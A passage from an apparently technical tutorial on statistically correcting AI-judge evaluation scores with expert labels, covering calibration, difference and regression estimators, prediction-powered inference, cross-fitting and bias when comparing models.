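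Calibration also compresses scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis (2026)* fitted isotonic regressions to 300 expert-panel scores of AI diagnoses and 30 of hospital ward diagnoses. The AI judges had been too strict, so calibration raised their scores, but the maximum stayed at 5, so the range narrowed. On the data used for fitting, the average calibrated score exactly matched the experts' average. Isotonic regression guarantees this match, so it is not evidence of accuracy on new cases.

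Researchers sometimes use quantile matching to make the whole distribution of the judge's scores match the experts'. It maps the judge's median to the experts' median, the judge's top tenth to the experts' top tenth, and so on. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on five data sets with five-point scales. A streaming version of quantile matching ranked first overall and reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points. Calibration left the rank correlation with human scores at 0.49, because a mapping that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two items.

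Quantile matching is less suitable than regression for estimating an average. For roughly normal scores, it gives a straight line with 1/ρ times the regression slope, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and expert's scores. With ρ = 0.5 and a very large pool, the estimate would be no more precise than one from the expert labels alone, while the regression slope would reduce the variance by a quarter.

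Subasic and colleagues also found that using ten times as many human labels reduced the error of individual predictions by only 4.3% when a method was fitted in one go. More labels still help when estimating an average, because the standard error keeps falling as they accumulate. The data set mattered more than the method. No method calibrated well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own scoring instructions, and the paper recommends a separate fit for each task.

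### Several judges

The regression can include several judges. Three yes-or-no judges produce eight combinations of verdicts, and 300 expert labels would be enough to roughly estimate the share of items the expert accepts in each. Ten judges produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for 300 labels, so the analyst needs a model, such as a linear regression with one weight per judge. Adding a judge improves the predictions little if it makes the same errors as one already included.

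*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System (2025)* combined ten judges, each assessing a different aspect of an answer, and tested the result on 2,000 examples. Learned combinations explained more of the variance in preferences than fixed rules such as averaging. Linearly rescaling the average, or the best single judge's score, gave a modest improvement. *Who Judges the Judge? (2025)* calibrated each judge with isotonic regression, then combined the judges into a jury using XGBoost, a method based on many decision trees. Such models can account for a judge that is reliable only on certain kinds of text, but they are more likely to overfit a small expert subsample.

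### Why a linear fit is safe

A linear fit with an intercept has a built-in protection. Let Ȳₙ and S̄ₙ be the average expert and cheap labels in the subsample, and S̄_N the average cheap label in the pool. Ordinary least squares chooses an intercept a and slope b for which the prediction errors in the subsample sum to zero:

Σ(Yᵢ − a − bSᵢ) = 0, so a = Ȳₙ − bS̄ₙ.

The average prediction over the pool is therefore

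a + bS̄_N = bS̄_N + (Ȳₙ − bS̄ₙ).

The right-hand side is the average of the judge's scaled labels plus the mean gap between the expert's labels and the judge's scaled labels. This is the regression estimator with λ = b, so the two methods give the same estimate. The same argument works with several judges or features, each with its own slope.

The estimate equals Ȳₙ + b(S̄_N − S̄ₙ), which adjusts the experts' average for the difference between the judge's averages in the pool and the subsample. Suppose that, by chance, the judge passed 210 of the 300 labelled answers, or 70%, and that experts accepted 172 of those and 16 of the other 90. The experts' average is 0.627. The judge passed only 66% of the pool and the slope is 0.641, so the estimate falls to 0.627 − 0.641 × 0.04 = 0.601. If the true relationship is curved, b is only an approximation, but S̄_N − S̄ₙ still averages zero over random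 subsamples. Any bias from estimating b on the same labels is small in large subsamples.

Ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes to limit overfitting, keeps this protection if the penalty leaves the intercept free, but not if it shrinks the intercept too. Logistic regression with a free intercept also makes the errors sum to zero, but the usual ordinal logistic model does not guarantee this for the average rating. Processing the predictions afterwards can also remove the protection. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores (2026)* fits a ridge regression, matches the distribution of its predictions to the human scores, and then rounds and clips them. This may suit the scoring of individual texts, but the average of the final scores is no longer protected.

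A very flexible model's errors can sum to zero on the labelled answers even if its predictions are wrong on average over the other 9,700. It could, for example, simply memorise all 300 expert labels. To correct for this, one can divide the labelled answers into, say, five parts, predict the labels in each part with a model fitted to the other four, and add the average error of those predictions to the pool average. The result is a form of the difference estimator.

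Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this correction with isotonic calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The 95% intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Allowing for calibration uncertainty raised coverage to 70–89%, and adding the correction with a bootstrap raised it to about 95%. GPT-5 supplied the "expert" labels, so the experiment tests the statistical method, not the judge's agreement with people. A calibration fitted on one model's answers needs a separate check before it is reused for another model, and it failed that check for a model instructed to be unhelpful.

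The proof also assumes a simple random subsample. If experts label 150 passed and 150 rejected answers, the shares 0.818 and 0.176 are still unbiased, because selection depended only on the judge's verdict. Weighting them by the judge's overall pass and rejection rates, 0.66 and 0.34, gives 0.60, whereas unweighted inversion gave 0.75. Selecting answers by their score can bias a straight line fitted to scores from 1 to 10 if the relationship is curved, so that fit needs the inverse-probability weights described earlier.

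### Judges that accept invalid feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study at the National University of Singapore, shows how much a small set of human labels can help with a lenient judge. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and extending the labels to five of those took about 200 hours. Most judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback.

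Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this leniency barely affected the judges' overall accuracy. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would overstate the share of valid feedback by only about two points. But it would be nearly useless for reducing the number of expert labels, since its ρ² would be about 0.06. About two-thirds of the items it rejected would be valid.

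The largest error by any single judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points, which put one model's valid share at 75.2% instead of 92.8%. Majority voting among the 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and repairing missing or badly formatted verdicts reduced it to 4.8 points. Marking feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges did so reduced it to 2.8 points.

Jain and colleagues then fitted a model that they call a regression, but it is closer to error-rate inversion than to regression calibration. It uses the same formula for the expected judge rate, with each model's share of valid feedback as the true rate. They estimated the 14 valid shares and 28 error rates together from the 196 pass rates, with penalties that kept the estimates close to the human-labelled values. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's feedback. Without human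 labels, its maximum error was 15.8 points. With one labelled data set it matched the best voting rule, and with five its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

Comparing the last figure, 1.2, with 2.8 overstates the improvement. Fitting on five data sets leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The valid shares were also similar, between 86.5% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model's share equals the average of the other five, without using a judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points. Using the judges roughly halved that error, but this required complete human labels for five models.

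### Adjusting for answer length

AI judges often favour long answers, so it seems natural to correct for length. Whether this helps depends on what the correction is fitted to. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a common approach that uses only the judge's own comparisons between pairs of answers. Leaving aside the order in which the judge sees them, the model is

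log-odds that the judge prefers a to b = (qₐ − q_b) + c(xₐ − x_b),

where q is an answer's quality, x its length and c the judge's preference for length. Adding δx to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether the judge prefers a long answer for its length or for its quality. In 48 sets of real judge verdicts, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

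The software still returns a value for c because the analyst has to supply a prior, a starting assumption about the likely values. The usual prior treats quality and length as unrelated, so the model attributes any link between the judge's preferences and length to bias. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, longer summaries really were better. When the method adjusted for length, the share of the best summaries it identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43. That result covers only 20 articles, but the share also fell on Nectar, from 0.58 to 0.52, with GPT-4's rankings as the standard.

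Human labels can show whether a judge favours long answers more than people do. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, and some pairs are built so that the worse answer looks more appealing. On one subset of these, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the humans. Xu and colleagues fitted a correction for length and formatting to the human verdicts, and the judge's agreement with humans on held-out pairs rose from 0.58 to 0.86. On ordinary pairs, where length was not misleading, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

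Regression calibration with length as a feature works the same way, because the expert labels determine how much weight length receives. The fit removes the credit for extra detail unless experts value it. Landesberg and Narayan found that including length improved their rankings of models.

Without enough expert labels for such a fit, an analyst can estimate c by having the judge compare short and long versions of the same content, which holds quality constant. Xu and colleagues also propose checking a length correction against a few trusted comparisons before using it. With at least ten of these, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though they put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6% of answer sets. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, however, it approved the correction in only 59% of trials on the sets where length was misleading.

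## Design-based correction: the difference and regression estimators

The difference estimator takes the judge's average over the whole pool and adds the mean gap between expert and judge in the subsample:

estimate = S̄_N + (Ȳₙ − S̄ₙ).

In the running example, the judge passes 66% of the pool. Of the 300 expert-labelled answers, the judge passes 198 and the experts accept 180. The mean gap is therefore (180 − 198)/300 = −0.06, and the estimate is 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60. The analyst doesn't need error rates or a fitted curve, and the same formula works for both scores and yes-or-no verdicts.

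### Why random selection is enough

Treat every label in the pool as a fixed number, including the expert labels that nobody has collected. Let dᵢ = Yᵢ − Sᵢ be the gap on item i. Chance enters only through the choice of which n items the experts see. In a simple random subsample, each item has probability n/N of selection, so the expected mean gap is

E[Ȳₙ − S̄ₙ] = (1/n) Σ (n/N) dᵢ = (1/N) Σ dᵢ = θ − S̄_N,

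where the sums run over the whole pool. Adding S̄_N, which the analyst knows exactly, gives θ.

This argument requires no assumption about the judge's errors. The judge could favour long answers, fail on one language or answer at random, and the expected value of the estimate would still be θ. A poor judge only makes the estimate noisier. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for any predictor chosen without looking at the data. This version also covers treatment effects in randomised experiments.

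The labelled items must still be chosen at random. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tried the method on 46,418 house prices, with predictions from satellite images. When they made expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to be labelled, every method they tested gave biased regression coefficients, including the analysis that used only the labelled houses. Unequal selection chances cause no bias if they are set in advance and used with the inverse-probability weights described earlier. The proof also covers only the average over the whole pool, so if one gap is estimated from several models' answers together, it may be wrong for each model.

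### Scaling the judge's labels

The difference estimator can overcorrect for an unlucky subsample. In the draw described earlier, the experts' average was 0.627 and the judge's pass rate was four points higher in the subsample than in the pool. The difference estimator subtracts all four points, giving 0.587. But because the judge also passes many bad answers, four extra points of passes imply only about 2.6 extra points of acceptable answers.

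The regression estimator scales the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = Ȳₙ + λ(S̄_N − S̄ₙ).

This estimator is the experts' average when λ = 0 and the difference estimator when λ = 1. The linear calibration fit is the same estimator with λ equal to the fitted slope, which gave 0.601 in the unlucky subsample. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because S̄_N − S̄ₙ averages zero over random subsamples. The analyst can therefore choose λ purely to reduce the variance.

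Suppose the pool is itself a random draw from a larger stream of answers, and let σ² be the variance of the expert labels. The pool's true rate then varies around the stream's with variance σ²/N, and the subsample adds its own error:

variance = σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(Y − λS).

Expanding the last factor gives σ² − 2λCov(Y, S) + λ²Var(S). This is smallest at

λ = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S),

the slope from regressing expert labels on cheap ones, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). Substituting this value gives

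variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N.

The part of the variance that the judge's labels explain is averaged over all N items, and the rest over only n. For yes-or-no labels, Tenenbein used this variance to find the cheapest mix of labels. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives the corresponding result for a wide class of statistics, including a classifier's true and false positive rates.

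In the running example, σ² is 0.24, Var(S) is 0.2244 and Cov(Y, S) is 0.144. The best λ is therefore 0.64, and ρ² is 0.385.

| Estimator | λ | Var(Y − λS) | Standard error | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0 | 0.240 | 0.028 | 300 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.176 | 0.024 | 404 |
| Regression | 0.64 | 0.148 | 0.022 | 479 |

With the regression estimator, 300 expert labels are as informative as about 480 would be without the judge, and the 95% margin of error falls from 5.5 points to 4.4. More judge labels would add little, since even an unlimited number would raise the 480 only to 488.

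The difference estimator can also be less precise than using the expert labels alone. Song and colleagues show that, with a small labelled share, this happens when Var(S) exceeds 2Cov(Y, S), or equivalently when the best λ is below one half. The regression estimator avoids this in large samples because λ shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes less informative. In practice the analyst estimates λ from the same expert labels, which adds a small error that matters mainly when there are few of them.

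Some software averages the judge's labels over only the 9,700 answers that the experts did not see. The best λ is then 0.64 × 9,700/10,000 = 0.62, and the estimate is exactly the same.

### Survey sampling and prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers use newer names for these estimators. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPI, whose estimate of an average is the difference estimator. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added λ, partly because plain PPI could give wider intervals than the labelled data alone.

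Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, compares the formulas and shows that survey statisticians had them decades earlier. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator in 1976, and PPI++ for an average matches the generalised regression estimator (GREG). Surveys traditionally used cheap information from a census or administrative records to predict answers that were expensive to collect, whereas an AI judge produces the prediction directly from the text.

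| Quantity | Machine learning | Survey sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Expert subsample | Labelled data set | Sample |
| Pool | Unlabelled data set | Finite population, or first-phase sample |
| Cheap label | Prediction | Auxiliary variable or predicted value |
| Mean gap, Ȳₙ − S̄ₙ | Rectifier | Mean residual |
| Weight, λ | Tuning parameter | Regression coefficient |
| Unbiased or nearly so with a poor judge | Valid whatever the model's quality | Design consistency |

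Mozer says that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged this history. The complaint is less fair to the original PPI paper, which states in its related work section that its estimator of an average is the difference estimator. The PPI++ paper mentions survey sampling only briefly and describes survey sampling techniques as limited to simple quantities.

PPI extended the idea beyond averages. To estimate the median expert score, for instance, the analyst takes each candidate value t, computes the share of the pool that the judge scores at t or below, and adds the experts' share minus the judge's share in the subsample. The confidence interval consists of every t whose corrected share differs from one half by no more than the margin of error. A similar correction works for the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. Searching through candidate values becomes impractical when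 a model has more than two or three coefficients, and PPI++ replaced the search with a faster calculation. Mozer also credits the PPI researchers with accessible software and with making the choice of λ explicit.

The original PPI paper counted the labels needed to reject a given hypothesis in six scientific applications. The reduction was largest in a study of protein structure, where PPI needed 316 labels instead of 799, and smallest in gene expression, where it needed 764 instead of 900. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449. Intervals that treated the predictions as true labels missed the true value in every application.

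In return, survey statisticians can offer PPI users some routine checks. Mozer recommends comparing the gaps between groups and reporting the design effect, which is the variance of the corrected estimate divided by the variance of the estimate from expert labels alone. In the running example it is 0.63. Analysts should also check that the same version of the judge labelled the whole pool. If a provider updates the model between labelling the subsample and labelling the rest, the gap measured on the old version may not apply to the new version's labels.

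### The pool or the stream behind it

Survey statisticians usually want the average over a particular finite population, such as the 10,000 answers in the pool. PPI papers usually target the average over the distribution that produced the data, which statisticians call a superpopulation. The estimate is the same for both targets, but its uncertainty differs.

If the target is the pool itself, the term σ²/N disappears, and the variance of the regression estimator is

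(1 − n/N) × σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

In the running example this barely matters, because the standard error is 0.0218 for the pool and 0.0224 for the stream. But if the pool had only 600 answers and the experts labelled 300 of them, the standard error would be 0.016 for the pool and 0.025 for the stream. If they labelled all 600, they would know the pool's true rate exactly, but the rate on future answers would still be uncertain.

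A team can reasonably use the narrower interval to report a score on a fixed benchmark, but it needs the wider one to predict how often a chatbot will give acceptable answers next month. That prediction also requires next month's questions to resemble those in the pool. Mozer draws the same distinction for randomised trials, between the effect on the participants and the effect on a wider population, and asks that the choice be "intentional rather than implicit".

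The usual PPI interval assumes that the labelled items and the pool are separate samples. Its variance for λ = 1 is Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N. With 300 labelled answers and a separate pool of 10,000, this variance gives a standard error of 0.0247, compared with 0.0244 when the 300 are part of the pool. Mozer's formula for the nested case has Var(S)/N instead of the σ²/N derived above, but the error is too small to matter here.

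### Comparison with error-rate inversion

Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, used efficiency theory to compare the corrections. This branch of statistics finds the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples, given the information available. Here the information is a judge label on every item and an expert label on a random share π of them. An estimator reaches the limit if it averages the following quantity over all items:

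μ(S) + (R/π) × (Y − μ(S)).

R is 1 if the experts labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and μ(S) is the average expert label among items with judge label S. The first term is the prediction from regression calibration. The second term corrects that prediction where an expert label exists, with extra weight because experts label only some items.

The difference estimator in effect sets μ(S) equal to S, as if experts accepted every answer that the judge passes and none that it rejects. In the running example, experts accept a share of 0.818 of the answers the judge passes and 0.176 of those it rejects. The regression estimator instead models μ(S) as a straight line. A yes-or-no judge gives only two possible scores, and a line can pass through any two points, so the regression estimator reaches the limit, as does maximum likelihood. With more possible scores, a line may not pass through every point,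 and the regression estimator can then fall short of the limit, as in the simulation described earlier.

That limit applies to estimators that use only the judge's label. The text of an answer may also help predict the expert label. Zou and colleagues point out that PPI makes the best use of everything known about an item only if the prediction equals the expected expert label given all that information, which is almost never true. They still see a case for PPI because it is easy to compute and the theoretically better estimators may not do better in small samples.

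Chen and colleagues also prove that the difference estimator has a lower large-sample variance than error-rate inversion unless the judge is perfect. There is a simple way to see why. Error rates estimated from the subsample always satisfy

S̄ₙ = (1 − specificity) + J × Ȳₙ,

and putting this into the inversion formula gives

inverted estimate = Ȳₙ + (1/J) × (S̄_N − S̄ₙ).

Inversion is therefore the regression estimator with λ = 1/J, which is greater than 1 for a judge that is informative but imperfect. The best λ is the share of answers that experts accept among those the judge passes, minus the share they accept among those it rejects, so it cannot be greater than 1. The variance rises symmetrically on either side of the best λ, so it is always higher at 1/J than at 1. In the running example, the best λ is 0.64 and inversion uses 1.67. On the unlucky subsample, inversion gives 0.557, the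 worst of the four estimates.

The next table adds standard errors for the two design-based estimators to those given earlier for inversion, again with a true rate of 0.60, a pool of 10,000 and 300 expert labels. The expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.028.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Inversion | Difference | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
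| 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| 0.60 | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| 0.55 | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.028 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters when the judge is very good. With a weak judge, inversion is useless and the difference estimator does worse than using the expert labels alone, while the regression estimator falls back on those labels.

The proof assumes that the labels are yes or no, J is positive, both samples are large, and the expert-labelled items are a random part of the same data. The last condition matters most in practice, because inversion remains the better choice for external labels if the judge's error rates carry over. A summary accompanying the paper on the ICML website describes the calibration approach as "often, though not always" more reliable.

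Chen and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 2,000 items, of which experts labelled about 20, 100 or 200. They varied the true rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. All the corrections produced 90% intervals with roughly the right coverage, although intervals from inversion tended to cover the true rate more than 90% of the time when labels were few and the judge was inaccurate. With about 20 labels, inversion was also noticeably biased. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, its intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from the regression estimator.

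The paper reports that the regression estimator's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the difference estimator's. The variance formulas suggest reductions that large only when the true rate is near 0 or 1. At a true rate of 0.5, they imply intervals about an eighth narrower for the best simulated judge and about a quarter narrower for the worst.

The test on real data used the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, split at random 1,000 times. Claude Opus 4 won 52.3% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% with Qwen3-235B.

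| Method | 90% intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Inversion | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| Difference | Slightly over 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Regression and maximum likelihood | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

The raw judge's intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent. They did very well when GPT-5.2 judged the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only because that judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel.

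The corrections rank as the theory predicts, but the example gives little reason to use a judge. Only a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49, served as expert labels, and the standard formula for that many votes gives a 90% interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide without a judge. With such weak judges and so few labels, the correction did not improve on using the labels alone.

### When the expert labels have already tuned the judge

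The unbiasedness proof assumes that the judge's labels are fixed before the subsample is drawn. Analysts often break this condition by rewriting the judge's prompt until it agrees with the experts on the 300 labelled answers, then using the same 300 to measure its remaining bias. The judge now tends to agree with the experts more on those answers than it would on the other 9,700, so the measured gap is too small. Chernozhukov and colleagues also describe the extreme case, in which a predictor memorises every expert label, like the flexible calibration model discussed earlier, and the correction is zero. Pasting labelled answers into the prompt as examples can have a similar effect.

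Even choosing between prompts can bias the corrected estimate. Suppose an analyst tries 20 prompts that all overstate the true rate by six points across the pool, and keeps the one with the smallest apparent bias on the 300 answers. Each prompt's mean gap has a standard error of 2.4 points. If the gaps have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chosen prompt will look about three points less biased than it is, on average. The corrected estimate will therefore be about three points too high on average, and the usual confidence interval will not account for the selection.

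Song and colleagues call this reuse double-dipping. They measured its effect by training a model to predict house prices and then correcting regression coefficients with PPI and PPI++. When they also used half of the 2,000 training houses for the correction, the 90% intervals for three of the four coefficients contained the true value only 47–54% of the time. When they trained the model on the 1,000 reused houses and 23,000 others, coverage was 92–93%, because the reused houses had little influence on the model. Models trained only on houses not used for the correction gave coverage between 88% and 97%.

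The simplest remedy is to tune the prompt on some of the labels and correct with the rest, but this reduces precision considerably. If 100 of the 300 labels are used for tuning, the standard error of the regression estimator rises from 0.022 to 0.027, almost as high as with 300 expert labels and no judge. Tuning would have to raise ρ² from 0.385 to about 0.59 to offset this.

Cross-fitting, the five-part procedure described earlier for flexible calibration models, lets every label serve both purposes. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapted this older technique to PPI. For prompt tuning in the running example, the steps would be as follows.

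1. Divide the 300 labelled answers at random into five groups of 60.
2. Set one group aside and tune the prompt on the other 240 answers.
3. Run the tuned judge on the 60 answers set aside and on the 9,700 unlabelled ones.
4. Add the mean gap on the 60 to the judge's average on the 9,700.
5. Repeat for the other four groups and average the five estimates.

Each prompt's bias is measured only on answers that were not used to tune it. Given the tuned prompt, the 60 answers set aside are still a fresh random sample, so the original proof applies to each of the five estimates and therefore to their average. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the averaged estimate is exactly unbiased whatever method produced the prompts, provided that the labelled and unlabelled answers are independent draws from the same source and the tuning does not use the unlabelled ones. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered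 Inference* (2026) attributes the need for cross-fitting to the average over labelled items. The average over unlabelled items does not require it, because those items played no part in the tuning.

The five prompts can differ because they are used only to estimate θ. But the usual variance formula holds in large samples only if the labels they produce become more alike as the number of expert labels grows. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that the regression estimator then has the same variance as it would with a fixed judge, with ρ² calculated from the average of the five tuned judges' labels.

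The separation must cover every decision that used the expert labels, including the wording of the instructions, the choice of examples and any pass mark. This is straightforward for automatic prompt optimisation, although the judge must label the answers that experts did not label five times over. It is harder when a person rewrites prompts by hand, because they cannot forget the 60 answers they have already read, so a separate set of labels for tuning is safer.

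Fitting λ does not require this separation, because a single slope cannot overfit 300 answers the way a prompt or a large model can.

Cross-fitting does not guarantee better precision. When Song and colleagues predicted house prices from only three weak predictors, cross-fitted PPI gave intervals as wide as, and sometimes wider than, those from the labelled houses alone. They suggest adding a weight like λ to prevent this.

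Chernozhukov and colleagues had better results with data from a randomised trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month and a comparison group $50 a month for three years. A language model predicted each participant's outcomes under both payments, and the analysis used the real outcomes of 10% of each group. Across 14 outcomes, using the model's predictions unmodified reduced the variance of the estimated effects by 8.5–42.7% compared with using the labelled participants alone. Fitting a combination of the predictions and other information about the participants increased the reduction to 15.3–45.6%. On average, the 95% intervals contained the full-data result 94.7% of the time.

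## Comparing models when the judge's errors differ between them

Most evaluations compare models, and a correction that is right for the average over a whole pool can be wrong for the difference between two models in it. Mozer considers an analyst who pools the expert labels for two groups, computes one mean gap between the expert and judge labels, and adds it to each group's judge rate. The gap cancels when the analyst subtracts one corrected rate from the other, leaving the difference between the raw judge rates, which the analyst could have computed without any expert labels.

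Suppose the pool holds 10,000 answers from model B, whose true rate is 0.80, in addition to those from the model in the running example, model A. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, so it passes 66% of A's answers and 78% of B's. The mean gap (expert minus judge) is −0.06 for A and +0.02 for B. With equal numbers of expert labels from each model, the pooled gap is −0.02. Applying it to both gives corrected rates of 0.64 for A and 0.76 for B, a difference of 12 points instead of the true 20.

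If δ is a model's mean gap, the bias in B's estimated lead is

bias = δ_A − δ_B = −0.06 − 0.02 = −0.08.

This formula does not depend on the number of expert labels, because more labels would only make the estimate of the pooled gap more precise, and that gap cancels. The 95% interval for the lead would be about 10.8 to 13.2 points, far from 20. A pooled regression estimator does even worse here, because it multiplies the 12 points by a fitted weight of about 0.63 and gives a lead of 7.5.

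Differential error is error that differs between the groups being compared. In this example the mean gaps differ only because the true rates do, but the error rates can differ too. If B's true rate were also 0.60 but its bad answers were so fluent that the judge passed half of them, the judge would pass 74% of B's answers. B would then seem to lead by eight points, even though the models were equally good.

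Mozer's example is a trial of a writing course in which a language model scores the essays. The course may teach pupils to write more structured essays, and the model may score those more accurately or more generously. If an analyst skips the correction and uses machine scores wherever expert scores are missing, the paper's formula gives a slightly smaller bias than with the correction, although Mozer says the bias would be even larger. When experts label the same share f of items for A and B, the uncorrected bias is (1 − f)(δ_A − δ_B), so with 3% labelled it would be 7.8 points instead of 8.

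### Separate corrections and corrected outcomes

Estimating the mean gap separately for each model corrects the comparison, however the judge's errors differ between them. A's rate becomes 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60 and B's becomes 0.78 + 0.02 = 0.80. With 300 expert labels per model, B's 20-point lead has a standard error of 2.9 points under the regression estimator. This method requires a separate expert subsample for every model.

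Separate corrections become awkward when an analyst wants to compare many models at once, or to allow for the language and difficulty of the prompts. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, solve this with design-based supervised learning (DSL). It gives each item a corrected outcome, which then takes the place of the expert label in an ordinary regression:

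Ỹᵢ = ĝ(Sᵢ, Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝ(Sᵢ, Xᵢ)).

Xᵢ holds the explanatory variables, such as which model wrote the answer. The function ĝ predicts the expert label from the judge's label and those variables, and can also use other features of the text. As before, Rᵢ is 1 for items that experts labelled and 0 for the rest, πᵢ is the inclusion probability, and the analyst fits ĝ by cross-fitting.

Suppose experts label 300 of A's 10,000 answers, so π = 0.03, and ĝ predicts 0.818 for an answer that the judge passed. If experts did not label the answer, its corrected outcome is 0.818. If they accepted it, the outcome is 0.818 + 0.182/0.03 = 6.9, and if they rejected it, 0.818 − 0.818/0.03 = −26.4. These values are not useful for assessing a single answer, but they average to the right figure because R/π averages 1 over repeated random selections. The two ĝ terms therefore cancel, and the expected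 value of Ỹᵢ is Yᵢ even if ĝ is a poor predictor.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the last step is a logistic regression whose coefficients β solve

Σ (Ỹᵢ − expit(Xᵢ′β)) Xᵢ = 0,

where expit converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If X includes an indicator for each model, these equations force the average fitted probability for each model to equal that model's average corrected outcome. Each model therefore gets its own correction, even if the analyst fits ĝ to all the models' answers together. The fit can borrow strength across models without carrying one model's bias over to another.

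Egami and colleagues simulated a regression with cheap labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. They then tested DSL on 18 data sets. One contained 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and the regression related whether a bill concerned the economy to its sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. GPT-3 supplied the cheap labels and was right about 68% of the time when half the bills were about the economy. Over 500 simulations at each sample size, only DSL and using the expert labels alone gave low bias and proper coverage. DSL's typical error was 14% lower than that of the expert labels alone, or 31% lower when GPT-3 was first given five examples.

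The other 17 tasks were to estimate how common a category was, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2 and 100 expert labels. Most of these data sets had about 500 documents. Four of the results follow, with bias and typical error in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy of cheap labels | Bias of cheap labels | Coverage, cheap labels | Coverage, DSL | Typical error, experts only | Typical error, DSL |
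|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 67.2% | 94.0% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 | 17.4% | 94.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

DSL's intervals were reliable throughout, but when the cheap labels were weak, its estimates were barely more accurate than those from the expert labels alone. On the emotion task, estimates from the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, 2.9 points, because the labels' bias happened to be small. The 17 tasks had no explanatory variables, so only the Congressional data tested DSL on comparisons between groups.

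Kluger and colleagues study an alternative that corrects the regression coefficients rather than the outcomes. The analyst first fits the regression to the cheap labels on the items that experts did not label. The analyst then fits the same regression twice on the expert subsample, once with expert labels and once with cheap ones, and adds the difference in each coefficient (expert minus cheap) to the first estimate. If the regression includes only a model indicator, this amounts to a separate difference estimator for each model. Their bootstrap intervals allow for weighted, stratified and clustered subsamples. Clustering matters here because experts often label several models' answers to the same prompt.

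### Borrowing expert labels from another model

Both methods require every item to have some chance of being labelled by experts. A team that tests a new model every week may want to reuse last month's expert labels instead. This works only if certain things stay the same between the old and new models, and those things differ for each correction. Lee and colleagues set out these assumptions for five estimators. The table applies them to model B when experts have labelled only model A's outputs. B's true rate is 0.80 in the last two columns.

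| Method | What must hold | Estimate for B, same error rates | Estimate for B, specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | Judge's rate equals B's true rate | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| A's expert labels alone | Same true rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Difference estimator | Same mean gap | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Regression calibration | Same share accepted at each verdict | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Error-rate inversion | Same sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 | 0.87 |

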